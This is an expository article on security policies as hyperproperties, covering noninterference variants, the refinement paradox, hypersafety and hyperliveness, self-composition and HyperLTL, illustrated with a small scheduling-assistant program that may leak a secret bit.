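# Security policies as hyperproperties and the refinement paradox

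## Systems as sets of runs, secrets and refinement

A security policy is a rule about what a system may do. Some policies apply to each run separately, such as the rule that a program must not send anything over the network after reading a private file. Others concern secrets, and a single run can't show whether a system satisfies them, because they depend on whether an outsider would have seen something different had the secret been different. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave a general theory of requirements on the whole set of runs a system can have, which they called hyperproperties. Many hyperproperties are subject to the refinement paradox, in which an engineer can take a system that reveals no secret, remove some of its possible behaviour without adding any, and end up with a system that leaks.

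Both notions belong to program verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that programs do what they should. Most work in the field has concerned single runs. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) still found rather few formal treatments of hyperproperties, despite their importance in security.

### Traces and trace properties

A trace is the record of one run of a system, as a sequence of states or events. Clarkson and Schneider use infinite sequences of states, and represent a run that terminates by repeating its last state for ever. In *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement*, Mantel (2001) uses finite sequences of events, such as sending or receiving a message. A system is then the non-empty set of all its possible traces. This description leaves out the source code and the hardware, so two programs with the same possible runs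 count as the same system.

A trace property is also a set of traces: the acceptable ones. A system T satisfies the trace property P when each of its traces, taken alone, is in P, or in symbols T ⊆ P. For the rule about the file and the network, which is Clarkson and Schneider's own example, the set is

NRW = { t : there are no positions i < j such that t[i] is a file read and t[j] is a network write },

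where t[i] is the state at position i of the trace t. A run that writes to the network ten times and then reads a file is in this set. A run that reads a file, computes for an hour and then sends one packet is outside it, and a system with that run among a million harmless ones violates the rule. An inspector with access to all the traces could take them one at a time, in any order, and forget each before turning to the next. Access control works in the same way, since it comes down to whether, within the run at hand, everyone who requested an operation had the right to it. The definition has proved stable: *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) has the same inclusion, S ⊆ T, for a system S and a trace property T.

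### Safety and liveness

Lamport first divided such requirements into two classes in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), a paper on programs with several processes running at once. He described the classes informally, and the exact definitions came later.

A safety property excludes some "bad thing". In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define this to mean that if a trace violates the property, then some finite initial part of the trace has no continuation that satisfies it. The violation therefore occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later undoes it. NRW is a safety property, because once a network write has followed a file read, the trace violates NRW whatever happens next. Mutual exclusion (two processes never execute a protected stretch of code at the same time) and partial correctness (a program never halts with a wrong answer)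 are also safety properties. A program that never halts satisfies partial correctness, which is one reason why safety alone is seldom enough.

A liveness property prescribes a "good thing". By definition, every finite partial run has some continuation that satisfies the property, however badly the run has gone so far. Examples include termination and guaranteed service, which requires that every request eventually receive a response. A user who has waited a year for a response cannot prove a violation, because the response may come tomorrow. The good thing can also be an endless series of events, as in starvation freedom, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often.

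Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given P, let P* be the set of traces whose every finite initial part has some continuation in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L contain all traces except those that are in P* but not in P. The intersection of P* and L is then exactly P. L is a liveness property because every partial run has a continuation in L. If a partial run has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L, because L contains P. If it has no continuation in P, it has none in P* either, so all its continuations are in L. The split is useful in practice because the two parts need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true at every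 step. To prove liveness, one typically looks for a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever.

### High, low and noninterference

Secrecy researchers label information "high" if it is secret and "low" if it is public, and they extend the labels to inputs, outputs and users. A low observer sees only low events. Researchers usually assume, as Mantel spells out, that low observers also know the full set of traces and can therefore work out which runs could have produced the events they see. Under this assumption, keeping the system's design confidential gives no protection.

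The classic requirement is noninterference, from *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982). One group of users, using certain commands, does not interfere with another group if what the first group does with those commands has no effect on what the second group can see. On a machine that takes commands from its users, this means that after any sequence of commands, each user in the second group must get the same output as if the machine had run from the start without the first group's uses of those commands. For example, if a file F does not exist at the start, and the commands for creating, writing, changing and deleting it do not interfere with a given user, then that user is always told that F does not exist, whatever others may have done to it.

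Goguen and Meseguer insisted on separating the security policy from the system, so that verification consists of showing that a model of the system satisfies the policy. They excluded the case of an outsider who infers a secret by combining pieces of information he is entitled to have. Their approach does cover integrity as well as secrecy. Mantel points out that if there is no flow from one group to another, the first group cannot corrupt what the second relies on.

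Noninterference has kept its meaning over four decades. Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, describes it as comparing what a low observer sees with what that observer would have seen without the high user's actions. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) gives a version in which any two traces with the same low inputs must have the same low outputs. Every version compares one run with another, so noninterference is not a trace property.

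### A scheduling assistant

A small example is enough to carry these notions. A scheduling assistant is a program that answers outsiders who want a meeting with its owner. Two slots in the calendar, A and B, are free. A third slot is busy, and the assistant has access to the reason, which the owner wants to keep private. Let a single bit h stand for the reason, say h = 0 for a dentist's appointment and h = 1 for a job interview. The bit is high and the offer is low. By its specification the assistant may offer A or B, and nothing more is laid down. That makes four traces:

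| Trace | Secret bit h | Slot offered |
|---|---|---|
| 0A | 0 | A |
| 0B | 0 | B |
| 1A | 1 | A |
| 1B | 1 | B |

The system is the set {0A, 0B, 1A, 1B}. It satisfies the safety property that the assistant never offers a busy slot, and the liveness property that every request eventually gets an offer. An outsider who receives an offer of A cannot tell 0A from 1A. The 1982 definition of noninterference does not apply directly to the assistant, because Goguen and Meseguer wrote it for deterministic machines, in which the commands determine the output. Here the same h can lead to either slot. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, discuss a similar program, which reads a secret number and then outputs either 0 or 1 to a low user. Whether it leaks the secret depends on how the program selects its output.

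### Where an open choice comes from

The freedom between A and B could have three different origins, and the four traces would be the same in each case.

The designer may not have settled the matter yet. Refsdal, Runde and Stølen call this underspecification in *Underspecification, Inherent Nondeterminism and Probability in Sequence Diagrams*, and give the example of a cash machine that has to hand over the money and return the card. The order does not matter to the person who writes the specification, who can leave it to those who build the machine. The finished machine needs only one of the two orders. A programmer who later adds the line "offer the earlier free slot" to the assistant settles the choice in the same way, before any outsider has written in.

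A choice can also stay open until the program runs. When several processes share a processor, the operating system's scheduler picks which goes next, and the program text leaves the order of their steps undetermined. An assistant that looks up both slots in parallel and offers whichever answer arrives first also leaves a choice open in this way. In theoretical work, "scheduler" more broadly means whatever resolves the open choices in a model. When a choice is resolved matters for secrecy, because a rule that a programmer fixes in advance without reference to h cannot depend on h, whereas a choice at run time might, for instance because one of the two look-ups takes longer when h = 1. Clarkson and Schneider therefore consider a scheduler's freedom reasonable provided that secret information cannot influence it. The formal model of O'Neill and colleagues covers only choices that look as if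 they were resolved before the program started, and they left choices that depend on the values of variables during the run to later work.

The remaining origin is a coin toss with known probabilities. The designer knows these probabilities, but a set of traces cannot record them. A fair coin and a coin that comes up A in 99 cases out of 100 yield the same four traces. O'Neill and colleagues call this probabilistic choice and keep "nondeterministic" for choices that a description leaves open and to which one is unable or unwilling to assign probabilities.

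The first and the last of these can look the same in a specification but require opposite things of the builder. A program that simulates a coin must be able to produce both heads and tails, so a builder who delivers only heads has failed to implement it. Refsdal and colleagues call this inherent nondeterminism and treat it as a probabilistic choice in which each probability is known only to be greater than zero. Both kinds can occur in one specification. If a die stands in for a coin, with odd numbers for heads and even numbers for tails, odd and even must both remain possible. It doesn't matter which odd or even number comes up, so a defective die that shows only 1 and 6 meets the specification. A plain set of six traces, one for each face, would not show which choices the builder may remove and which must stay open.

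### Refinement as the removal of traces

Programmers who need to prove a large program correct seldom do so in one piece. In stepwise refinement, they start with a specification that fixes only what the program has to achieve, then replace it with a series of more concrete ones until they reach one that a computer can execute. For example, they might replace a specification of a queue with one that stores the queue in an array. Such a step also changes the vocabulary, so the programmer needs a mapping from concrete to abstract behaviour. When the vocabulary is fixed, one specification refines another if the second permits every behaviour that the first permits. For systems, this means that T′ refines T when T′ ⊆ T. Mantel describes this as removing nondeterminism, because each design decision rules out some of the runs that were possible before.

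Refinement appeals to engineers because it preserves everything they have proved about single runs. If T satisfies the trace property P, then T ⊆ P, and if T′ refines T, then T′ ⊆ T, so T′ ⊆ P. This holds for liveness as well as safety. Refinement in this sense removes complete runs from the set and never cuts a run short, so it cannot make a program stop before the good thing happens. The one degenerate case is the empty set of traces, which satisfies every trace property because it has no member that could fail. The condition that a system be non-empty excludes this case.

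Mantel explains that in stepwise development, requirements checked at one stage should not need checking again at the next. Otherwise, developers would have to start checking afresh at every step, which he considers too expensive, or wait for the finished design, when enforcing the requirements may cripple the system and waste the whole effort. According to *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, the stepwise method is well established for safety properties, but it tends not to preserve security properties.

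The scheduling assistant has fifteen refinements, including the original, because a set of four traces has fifteen non-empty subsets. Six of them contain runs for only one value of h. These meet the definition of refinement, but no programmer could implement them, because h, the reason for the owner's busy slot, is an input that the programmer can't choose. In the other nine, both values of h remain possible, and for each value the assistant offers A only, B only, or either. All fifteen satisfy the two earlier trace properties, that the assistant never offers a busy slot and that every request gets an offer.

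## Why noninterference is a property of sets of runs

Nine versions of the scheduling assistant leave both values of h possible. The version {0A, 1A} always offers slot A. The version {0A, 1B} offers A when the owner has a dentist's appointment and B when it is a job interview, so anyone who knows the program can infer the secret from the offer. Yet neither of its runs is objectionable on its own, because 0A also occurs in {0A, 1A} and 1B also occurs in a program that always offers B. A security policy that allows {0A, 1A} and forbids {0A, 1B} must therefore be a property of whole sets of runs.

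### Hyperproperties and lifts

A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. Clarkson and Schneider interpret it as the collection of all systems that a security policy allows, so a system T satisfies a hyperproperty H when T ∈ H. The system satisfies a trace property P when T ⊆ P, which means that each trace in T belongs to P. Membership in H depends instead on the whole set T, so H may allow T while forbidding both a larger set and a smaller one.

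Every trace property has a counterpart among the hyperproperties. To express the same policy as P, a hyperproperty must allow exactly the systems that satisfy P, which are the sets T with T ⊆ P. The collection of all subsets of P is its powerset, and Clarkson and Schneider call this the lift of P:

[P] = { T : T ⊆ P }.

If P is the rule "offer only A", then P = {0A, 1A}, and its lift contains {0A}, {1A} and {0A, 1A}. The lift also contains the empty set, which is not a system.

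The assistant's four traces form fifteen possible systems, one for each nonempty set of traces. A security policy is a set of systems, so it can allow or forbid each one independently, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible policies. Only sixteen of these are lifts of trace properties, one for each subset of the four traces.

### The formulas for noninterference

For a trace t, let evHin(t) be its sequence of high inputs, evL(t) its sequence of low events (both inputs and outputs), and ε the empty sequence. In the assistant, the high input is the bit h, and the low events are the outsider's request and the offer.

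Clarkson and Schneider write Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference as

GMNI = { T : T is a deterministic state machine, and for every t in T there is a t′ in T with evHin(t′) = ε and evL(t′) = evL(t) }.

For every run, there is a run without any high input that looks the same to a low observer. Because the machine is deterministic, that run is the one produced by deleting the high commands, as in the 1982 definition.

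The assistant's h always has a value, so to apply this we let h = 0 mean that the owner has entered nothing and h = 1 that the owner has entered something. The program {0A, 1A} satisfies GMNI because 0A and 1A look the same from outside. The program {0A, 1B} violates it because no run without high input leads to an offer of B. The original assistant, with all four traces, violates it because it is not deterministic.

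Dropping the determinism condition would not give a good policy for such systems. Consider {0A, 0B, 1A}, a program that may offer either slot when h = 0 but offers only A when h = 1. Each of its runs has a counterpart without high input, yet anyone who sees B offered can infer that h = 0. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, studied this weakened requirement under the name "generalized noninference" and ranked it the weakest of the four policies he compared.

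Generalized noninterference, which McCullough introduced for nondeterministic systems, closes the gap by comparing every run with every other:

GNI = { T : for all t₁ and t₂ in T there is a t₃ in T with evHin(t₃) = evHin(t₁) and evL(t₃) = evL(t₂) }.

GNI requires that, for any two runs, some run of the system combines the secret from the first with the visible part of the second. The original assistant satisfies GNI because all four combinations of its two secrets and two offers are possible. The program {0A, 0B, 1A} violates it because combining the secret from 1A with the visible part of 0B gives 1B, which is missing. The formula doesn't constrain high outputs, so what high users see in t₃ may differ from what they see in both other runs. It comes from McLean, who acknowledged that it is weaker than McCullough's original definition, in which a change in the high inputs could alter high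 outputs only from that point on.

Observational determinism takes a stricter line:

OD = { T : for all t and t′ in T, if t[0] =L t′[0], then t ≈L t′ }.

Two states are related by =L, and two traces by ≈L, when a low observer cannot tell them apart. Every run of the assistant starts with the same request, so OD requires every run to end in the same offer. The original assistant violates OD, although its offer reveals nothing about h, because the runs 0A and 0B have the same secret but end in different offers.

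OD is this strict because an outside observer can't tell variation caused by a secret from variation caused by a nondeterministic choice, so it forbids both. In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) give the example of a program that sets a public variable to 1 if the secret h is 0, and to 0 otherwise. The program is deterministic, but someone who sees only the public variable can't see why it varies.

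The nine programs sort as follows.

| Slots the assistant may offer | Number of programs | GMNI | GNI | OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same single slot for both values of h | 2 | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Either slot for both values of h | 1 | violated | satisfied | violated |
| A for one value of h, B for the other | 2 | violated | violated | violated |
| Either slot for one value of h, a single slot for the other | 4 | violated | violated | violated |

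The policies disagree only about the program that can choose freely whatever the secret is. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* gives a larger example of the same disagreement. In a conference system, a reviewer may see the reviews and decisions for her own articles but not for the others. If the editor always adopts the most favourable recommendation for an article, the system satisfies both GNI and the stricter requirement that equal low inputs lead to equal low outputs. If the editor may adopt any of the recommendations for that article, only GNI holds. If the editor may use the recommendations for all articles, GNI fails too, because secret reviews then affect decisions that the reviewer can see. These results come from an automatic checker run on up to three reviewers and three articles.

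How strict OD is depends on how ≈L is defined. Zdancewic and Myers, from whom Clarkson and Schneider took the policy, ignore repetitions of the same state and treat two traces as alike if they differ only in that one stops changing earlier. An assistant that offers A when h = 0 and hangs when h = 1 satisfies their version, though its silence reveals h. Clarkson and colleagues mention a loop that satisfies OD but leaks h through its running time. It counts h down to zero, so it runs longer for larger h, which an outsider with a clock can measure.

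### Why no trace property is equivalent

Suppose some trace property P were equivalent to OD, so that for every system T, T ⊆ P exactly when T ∈ OD. Take any trace t. The system {t} satisfies OD because t can only be compared with itself, so {t} ⊆ P and t is in P. Since t could be any trace, P contains every trace, and so every system satisfies P. But {0A, 1B} violates OD, so there is no such P.

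The result does not depend on systems like {t}, which nobody could build because h is an input. The programs {0A, 1A} and {0B, 1B} allow both values of h, and both satisfy GMNI, GNI and OD. A trace property equivalent to any of these policies would have to contain all four of the programs' traces. It would then also accept {0A, 1B}, which violates all three policies. In general, a trace property that accepts some systems must also accept every system made up of their traces, including some that a secrecy policy must reject.

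The singleton argument also works for GNI, since t can serve as its own t₃. The program {0A, 1B} violates OD because its two runs start alike and end differently, and adding runs can't fix this. It violates GNI because it lacks the runs 0B and 1A. Adding them turns it into the original assistant, which satisfies GNI. Two observed runs can therefore be enough to show that a program violates OD, which Clarkson and Schneider call 2-safety, but no number of observed runs can show that it violates GNI while further runs remain possible.

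McLean's proof starts with the system that contains all traces. That system satisfies a policy like GNI, because every secret occurs in it together with every visible behaviour. An equivalent trace property would have to contain all traces, and would then accept a system that repeats each high input as a low output one step later. The proof works because GNI can hold for a system and fail for part of it. It does not cover OD, which is subset-closed and which the system of all traces violates. McLean insisted that a policy's failing when a system loses traces is different from its not being a trace property. OD is an example of the difference, since it still holds when a system loses traces but is not a trace property.

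HyperLTL, the logic that Clarkson and colleagues designed for hyperproperties, makes the difference between OD and GNI easy to see. Ordinary linear-time temporal logic describes one trace at a time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". HyperLTL adds names for traces, so one formula can compare several of them. OD has the form ∀π ∀π′, followed by a comparison of the two traces, and GNI has the form ∀π ∀π′ ∃π″. The notation also makes it easy to permit deliberate disclosure. A password checker has to reveal whether a guess is right, which strict noninterference forbids, so Clarkson and colleagues weaken OD to compare only runs in which the guess has the same result.

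### Access rights and response times

Some requirements that seem to concern a whole system are trace properties. Access control is one, since it compares each operation only with the rights that held just before it in the same run. Permission is a poor substitute for noninterference, because the program {0A, 1B} can satisfy access control in every run if the owner has given the assistant access to the calendar, as is the case here. The assistant causes the leak by what it does with information it was allowed to read.

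A service contract might limit the mean response time in each run to one second. This is a trace property, since each run can be checked separately. If the contract instead limits the mean over all runs, it is not a trace property. Suppose a system has two runs, each with a single request, and the response takes 0.4 seconds in one run and 1.2 seconds in the other. The overall mean is 0.8 seconds, so the system complies. A trace property equivalent to the contract would therefore have to contain the slow run. But then a system with only the slow run would also satisfy the property, even though its mean of 1.2 seconds breaks the contract. This example does not involve secrecy, so hyperproperties are not confined to information flow. Clarkson and Schneider add that a system with infinitely many response times needs a special definition of the mean, and that in some cases no mean exists.

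Abadi and Lamport had already noticed that the average over all runs is not a property of traces. According to McLean, they did not consider this a serious limitation, because the average over a long stretch of a single run is a good enough approximation. McLean doubted that secrecy could be approximated as conveniently. One could call a trace secure if knowing its low events does not help to compute its high inputs, and make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. He thought that this would sacrifice the simplicity that had led people to choose such policies.

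### McLean's earlier definition

Clarkson and Schneider credit McLean as the first to formalize security policies as properties of trace sets. He was writing about possibilistic policies, which concern what can happen and ignore how probable it is. He concluded that these policies are sets of trace sets, which is how Clarkson and Schneider later defined hyperproperties. He thanked Jim Gray for first pointing out to him that they are not trace properties.

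McLean developed the idea only as far as he needed to study what happens to secrecy when engineers connect two secure systems. He described each policy by a function that interleaves two traces into a third. A system satisfies the policy if interleaving any two of its traces always produces another of its traces. GNI fits this pattern, with t₃ as the interleaving of t₁ and t₂.

Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, objected that such functions capture only some security policies. They proposed grouping the traces that look the same to a low user and defining a security property as a condition that every group must meet. An outsider who receives an offer of A from the original assistant cannot distinguish 0A from 1A, so these traces form a group, and secrecy requires that the group include both values of h. This comes close to how one would naturally explain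 secrecy, but it cannot express observational determinism (OD). The programs {0A, 1A} and {0B, 1B} each satisfy OD, so both groups would have to meet the condition. The original assistant consists of these two groups, so it would also meet the condition, even though it violates OD. Clarkson and Schneider's definition places no restriction on the form of a policy, so it covers both GNI and OD.

### Complete by definition

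One objection is that this generality follows from the definitions. Clarkson and Schneider model a system as a set of traces and equate security policies with properties of systems. Every such property is a set of sets of traces, so every security policy is a hyperproperty "by definition", as they say. They looked for policies that might not be hyperproperties. One candidate was diversity, which requires several systems to do the same job with different internal details and so concerns a set of systems. But diversity is a hyperproperty of a single system that combines them all.

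The claim of completeness depends on what the traces record. In *Concurrent Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Olderog (2023) describe a system in which a secret event h₁ or h₂ occurs, followed by two public events l₁ and l₂. After h₁, the public events are independent and can happen in either order. After h₂, the system picks one of the two orders. If the runs are written as sequences, l₁l₂ and l₂l₁ are each possible after either secret, so the system satisfies GNI. But an outsider who interacts with the system and insists on having l₁ first will always succeed after h₁, and may get stuck after h₂. Finkbeiner and Olderog therefore use traces that also record which events are independent of each other, and with these traces the system violates GNI. Clarkson and Schneider handle such cases similarly, by putting more information into each state.

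A richer record can even turn a rule about information flow into a trace property. Finkbeiner and Olderog point out that if traces show which events depend on which, one can forbid low events from depending on high ones and check this run by run. This rule is stricter than secrecy requires. In another of their systems, the public events follow the secret one and are the same whatever the secret was, so an outsider learns nothing, but the rule still forbids the system.

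Clarkson and Schneider found that every information-flow policy they examined is a hyperproperty and not a trace property, which they call suggestive. Proving this in general would require a formal definition of information-flow policies, and there is no generally accepted one. They still believe that information flow involves correlations between runs, not within them.

The value of the theory depends on its theorems. Clarkson and Schneider extend Alpern and Schneider's result to hyperproperties: every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. They identify exactly which hyperproperties still hold when traces are removed. They also show that ordinary methods for safety properties can be used to check a hyperproperty when a fixed number of runs is enough to expose any violation. The common definition also made it possible to develop a common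 logic, HyperLTL. Clarkson and colleagues proved that an algorithm can decide whether a finite-state system satisfies a HyperLTL formula, though they judged their 2014 prototype impractical for real-world programs.

Clarkson and Schneider did not find complete proof methods for all hyperproperties. Cousot and Wang (2024), in *Calculational Design of Hyperlogics by Abstract Interpretation*, trace one difficulty to the definition T ∈ H. To prove a trace property P, it is enough to find a simpler set of traces that contains T and lies within P. Membership in H depends on exactly which traces T has, so a proof method that covers every hyperproperty must describe the program's behaviour exactly. For a program with loops, this would mean finding the strongest invariant for each loop, which Cousot and Wang consider an extreme requirement. They therefore look for restricted classes of hyperproperties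 with simpler proof rules. Much of this work has focused on subset-closed hyperproperties, according to *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026), because they allow proofs by approximation.

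## Which violations a finite number of runs can reveal

Suppose an auditor can start the scheduling assistant as often as she likes and stop any run to begin another. Unlike the outsider who receives the offers, she also sees the secret bit h. At any moment she has seen a finite number of runs, each up to some point. Clarkson and Schneider call such a finite set of finite traces an observation and classify hyperproperties by what an observation can establish.

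A system T extends an observation M, written M ≤ T, when every trace in M is the beginning of some trace in T. T may also have runs that the auditor has not seen, so an observation cannot show that the system is unable to do something. Even if a thousand runs with h = 1 have all ended in an offer of A, the next may end in B. Clarkson and Schneider considered definitions under which an observation would also rule out behaviour, but rejected them because someone watching a black box cannot see that a choice is missing.

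### Hypersafety and k-safety

The bad thing in a safety property is a finite trace that no continuation can put right. Clarkson and Schneider replace it with a finite set of finite traces. A hyperproperty H is hypersafety if, for every T outside H, there is an observation M such that

M ≤ T, and every T′ with M ≤ T′ is also outside H.

Once a finite number of runs reveals a violation of a hypersafety property, neither extending those runs nor adding others can repair it. Observational determinism (OD) is hypersafety because every system whose runs include both 0A and 1B violates it.

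If k traces are always enough to show a violation, the hyperproperty is k-safety. The 1-safety hyperproperties are exactly the lifts of ordinary safety properties, and OD is 2-safety. Dardinier and Müller (2023) point out in *Hyper Hoare Logic* that larger values of k occur outside security. Showing that a program's comparisons are not transitive takes three runs, which compare a with b, b with c, and a with c. Showing that a function f is not associative takes four, because each side of f(f(a, b), c) = f(a, f(b, c)) calls f twice.

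Limits on the size of a leak also have this form. One measure, min-entropy, reflects how much the leak improves an outsider's chance of guessing the secret in one attempt. For a deterministic program whose secret is equally likely to take any of its values, Clarkson and colleagues express "at most n bits leak" as the requirement that among any 2ⁿ + 1 runs with the same low inputs, at least two look the same to a low observer. Showing a violation therefore takes two runs when n = 0 and 1,025 when n = 10.

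Some hypersafety policies have no such bound. In secret sharing, a system splits a secret into k shares, and anyone who has all k can reconstruct it. Let SecSₖ be the policy that the system must not output all k shares, even in different runs. This is k-safety, since k runs that output one share each are enough to show a violation. Let SecS be the intersection of SecSₖ over all k. (Clarkson and Schneider's formula has a union here, but their wording and argument require an intersection.) A system that violates SecS violates SecSₖ for some k, so finitely many runs expose it, and SecS is hypersafety. But SecS is not k-safety for any k. A system that splits its secret into k + 1 shares and outputs each in a different run violates SecS, but any k of its runs leave out at least one share, so a system with only those k runs satisfies SecS.

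### Hyperliveness

A hyperproperty H is hyperliveness if every observation M has an extension T′ in H. This means that, whatever runs have been observed, some system that could produce them satisfies the policy. The limit on the mean response time over all runs is an example, because adding enough runs with quick responses will bring the mean below the limit. A limit on the longest response time is a safety property, because a single response that exceeds it violates it permanently.

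Generalized noninterference (GNI) is hyperliveness too, since further runs can always supply the missing combinations, as 0B and 1A do for {0A, 1B}. Clarkson and Schneider prove the same for all possibilistic information-flow policies, using Mantel's result that each of them corresponds to a closure operator. This is a function Cl that adds the traces the policy requires to a set T and removes none, so T ⊆ Cl(T). The policy allows exactly the sets that Cl can produce. For any observation, repeating the last state of each trace forever and then applying Cl gives a set that contains all the observed runs and satisfies the policy.

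The only hyperproperty that is both hypersafety and hyperliveness is the trivial one that allows everything. If a hypersafety hyperproperty forbids a system, some observation of that system has no extension that the hyperproperty allows, and hyperliveness rules this out. Possibilistic policies are hyperliveness, so those that forbid anything are never hypersafety. A tester who treats the system as a black box can therefore never prove that it violates GNI. A thousand offers of A in a row may be good statistical evidence that B never comes, but GNI concerns only what is possible.

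Knowledge about the system can change which violations a finite number of runs can reveal. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference (GMNI) applies only to deterministic machines. As a policy on arbitrary trace sets, it is not hypersafety, because a system can violate it merely by being nondeterministic, and an observation may not prove that violation conclusively. If the auditor knows that the machine is deterministic, two runs prove a violation when one has no high inputs and the other has the same low inputs but different low outputs, and no further run can undo it. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define both classes relative to a set of systems, and GMNI is hypersafety relative to the deterministic machines.

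### The intersection theorem

Many practical requirements combine the two kinds. Clarkson and Schneider mention a medical information system that must keep patients' records confidential and eventually notify patients whenever someone has accessed their records. Confidentiality is hypersafety if it means OD, and notification is a liveness requirement.

Every hyperproperty H is the intersection of a hypersafety part and a hyperliveness part. The proof extends Alpern and Schneider's construction from sets of traces to sets of trace sets. Let Safe(H) contain the trace sets T for which every observation of T has an extension in H. Let Live(H) contain everything in H and everything outside Safe(H). Since Safe(H) includes all of H, the intersection of Safe(H) and Live(H) is exactly H. The proof that Safe(H) is hypersafety and Live(H) is hyperliveness follows the one for trace properties, with observations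 in place of partial runs.

Termination-sensitive noninterference is neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness. It requires that two runs with the same low inputs either both run for ever or both stop with the same low result. The earlier assistant that offers A when h = 0 and hangs when h = 1 violates this policy, but the auditor sees only a finished run with an offer of A and another run that has been silent for an hour. The silent run may yet end in an offer of A, so every observation of this system can be extended to satisfy the policy, and the policy is therefore not hypersafety. It is not hyperliveness either, because no extension of the finished runs 0A and 1B satisfies it.

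Terauchi and Aiken called this policy "2-liveness" because two possibly infinite traces can refute it. Clarkson and Schneider reply that refutation is characteristic of safety. In their view, the policy has a bad thing that takes infinitely long to observe, and no good thing.

The theorem still splits it. For programs that map an initial state to a final one, the hypersafety part is termination-insensitive noninterference, which compares only runs that terminate. The hyperliveness part allows every program that satisfies the full policy or violates the termination-insensitive one. Dropping the hyperliveness part makes verification easier but can allow large leaks. For example, a program that outputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and hangs when it reaches the secret number, satisfies Zdancewic and Myers's version of OD, since any two of its runs differ only in that one stops producing output earlier.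 An outsider who waits long enough can learn the whole secret.

### Self-composition

Tools for proving safety properties examine one run at a time, whereas a 2-safety policy compares two. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, showed how to use such tools anyway, by combining a program with a copy of itself. Let P be the program

if h > 0 then l := 1 else l := 0

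where h is high and l is low. It never copies h into l, but the branch it takes depends on h, and l shows which branch that was.

Renaming every variable gives a copy P′:

if h′ > 0 then l′ := 1 else l′ := 0

P and P′ share no variables, so neither can affect the other. One run of the program P; P′, which runs P and then P′, therefore contains two independent runs of P. Noninterference for P becomes an ordinary requirement on each run of P; P′, namely that if l = l′ at the start, then l = l′ at the end, whatever the values of h and h′.

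Suppose that l and l′ both start at 0, with h = 1 and h′ = 0. The condition at the start holds. P takes its first branch and sets l to 1. Then P′ takes its second branch and sets l′ to 0. The combined run ends with l ≠ l′, so P leaks. There are four cases in all:

| h | h′ | Final l | Final l′ | l = l′? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 1 | 1 | yes |
| positive | not positive | 1 | 0 | no |
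| not positive | positive | 0 | 1 | no |
| not positive | not positive | 0 | 0 | yes |

If the programmer changes the second branch to l := 1, both variables end at 1 in every case, and the check proves that the program is secure. A type system that forbids every assignment to a low variable under a high condition would reject both versions of the program.

The logic of Dardinier and Müller can prove the leak directly, because its assertions describe sets of states. Suppose the initial states all agree on l and include both a state with h > 0 and a state with h ≤ 0. One can then derive that two final states differ on l. The condition on h is necessary because a set of initial states in which h is always positive would not reveal the leak.

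Running the copies one after the other has a weakness: if P never stops, P′ never starts. Barthe and colleagues noted that other ways of combining the copies also work, including running them in parallel. For a system S, the parallel self-composition S × S has a trace for every pair of runs,

(t[0], t′[0]) (t[1], t′[1]) (t[2], t′[2]) …, with t and t′ in S,

and each of its states is a pair of states of S. Terauchi and Aiken extended the method from noninterference to 2-safety in general, though their definition covered only deterministic programs and ignored runs that do not stop.

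Clarkson and Schneider removed these restrictions and extended the result from two copies to k. Let Sᵏ be the system that runs k copies of S side by side. For every k-safety hyperproperty H there is a safety property P such that

S satisfies H exactly when Sᵏ satisfies P.

Each bad thing for H has at most k finite traces, which can be written side by side as a single trace of k-tuples. P forbids every combined run that begins with such a trace. If S violates H, it has runs that together extend some bad thing, and Sᵏ has a combined run with those runs side by side. Conversely, any combined run of Sᵏ that P forbids consists of runs of S that together extend a bad thing. One can therefore verify H by looking for an invariant of Sᵏ.

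If S has n states, Sᵏ can have nᵏ, so a system with 1,000 states has up to a million pairs and a billion triples. Proving that at most one bit leaks takes three copies, and proving a limit of ten bits in this way would take 1,025. For SecS, no fixed number of copies is enough. Some of the work is redundant, since the two failing cases in the table are the same comparison with the copies exchanged. *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (Correnson, Nießen and colleagues, 2024) reports that tools can exploit such symmetries to speed up the search drastically.

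### Writing the policies in HyperLTL

HyperLTL, the logic with names for traces, lets a user give policies of both kinds to the same tool. In the notation of Finkbeiner, l is a low input, o a low output, h a high input, and G means "at every step from now on". The subscripts give the run to which each value belongs. OD is then

∀π ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′).

For any two runs, if their low inputs agree at the start, their low outputs agree at every step. GNI is

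∀π ∀π′ ∃π″. G ((h_π ↔ h_π″) ∧ (l_π′ ↔ l_π″) ∧ (o_π′ ↔ o_π″)).

The run π″ plays the part of t₃ in the earlier definition.

A formula with only universal quantifiers suits self-composition, because the condition after the quantifiers has to hold for every combination of runs. An existential quantifier removes this requirement. The original assistant, which may offer either slot for either value of h, has four runs and therefore 64 combinations of three. For each choice of π and π′, exactly one of the four runs can serve as π″, so the condition holds in 16 combinations and fails in 48. The assistant still satisfies GNI, because each pair of π and π′ needs only one suitable π″. A checker has to find that run for every pair, and to show a violation it must prove that some pair has none.

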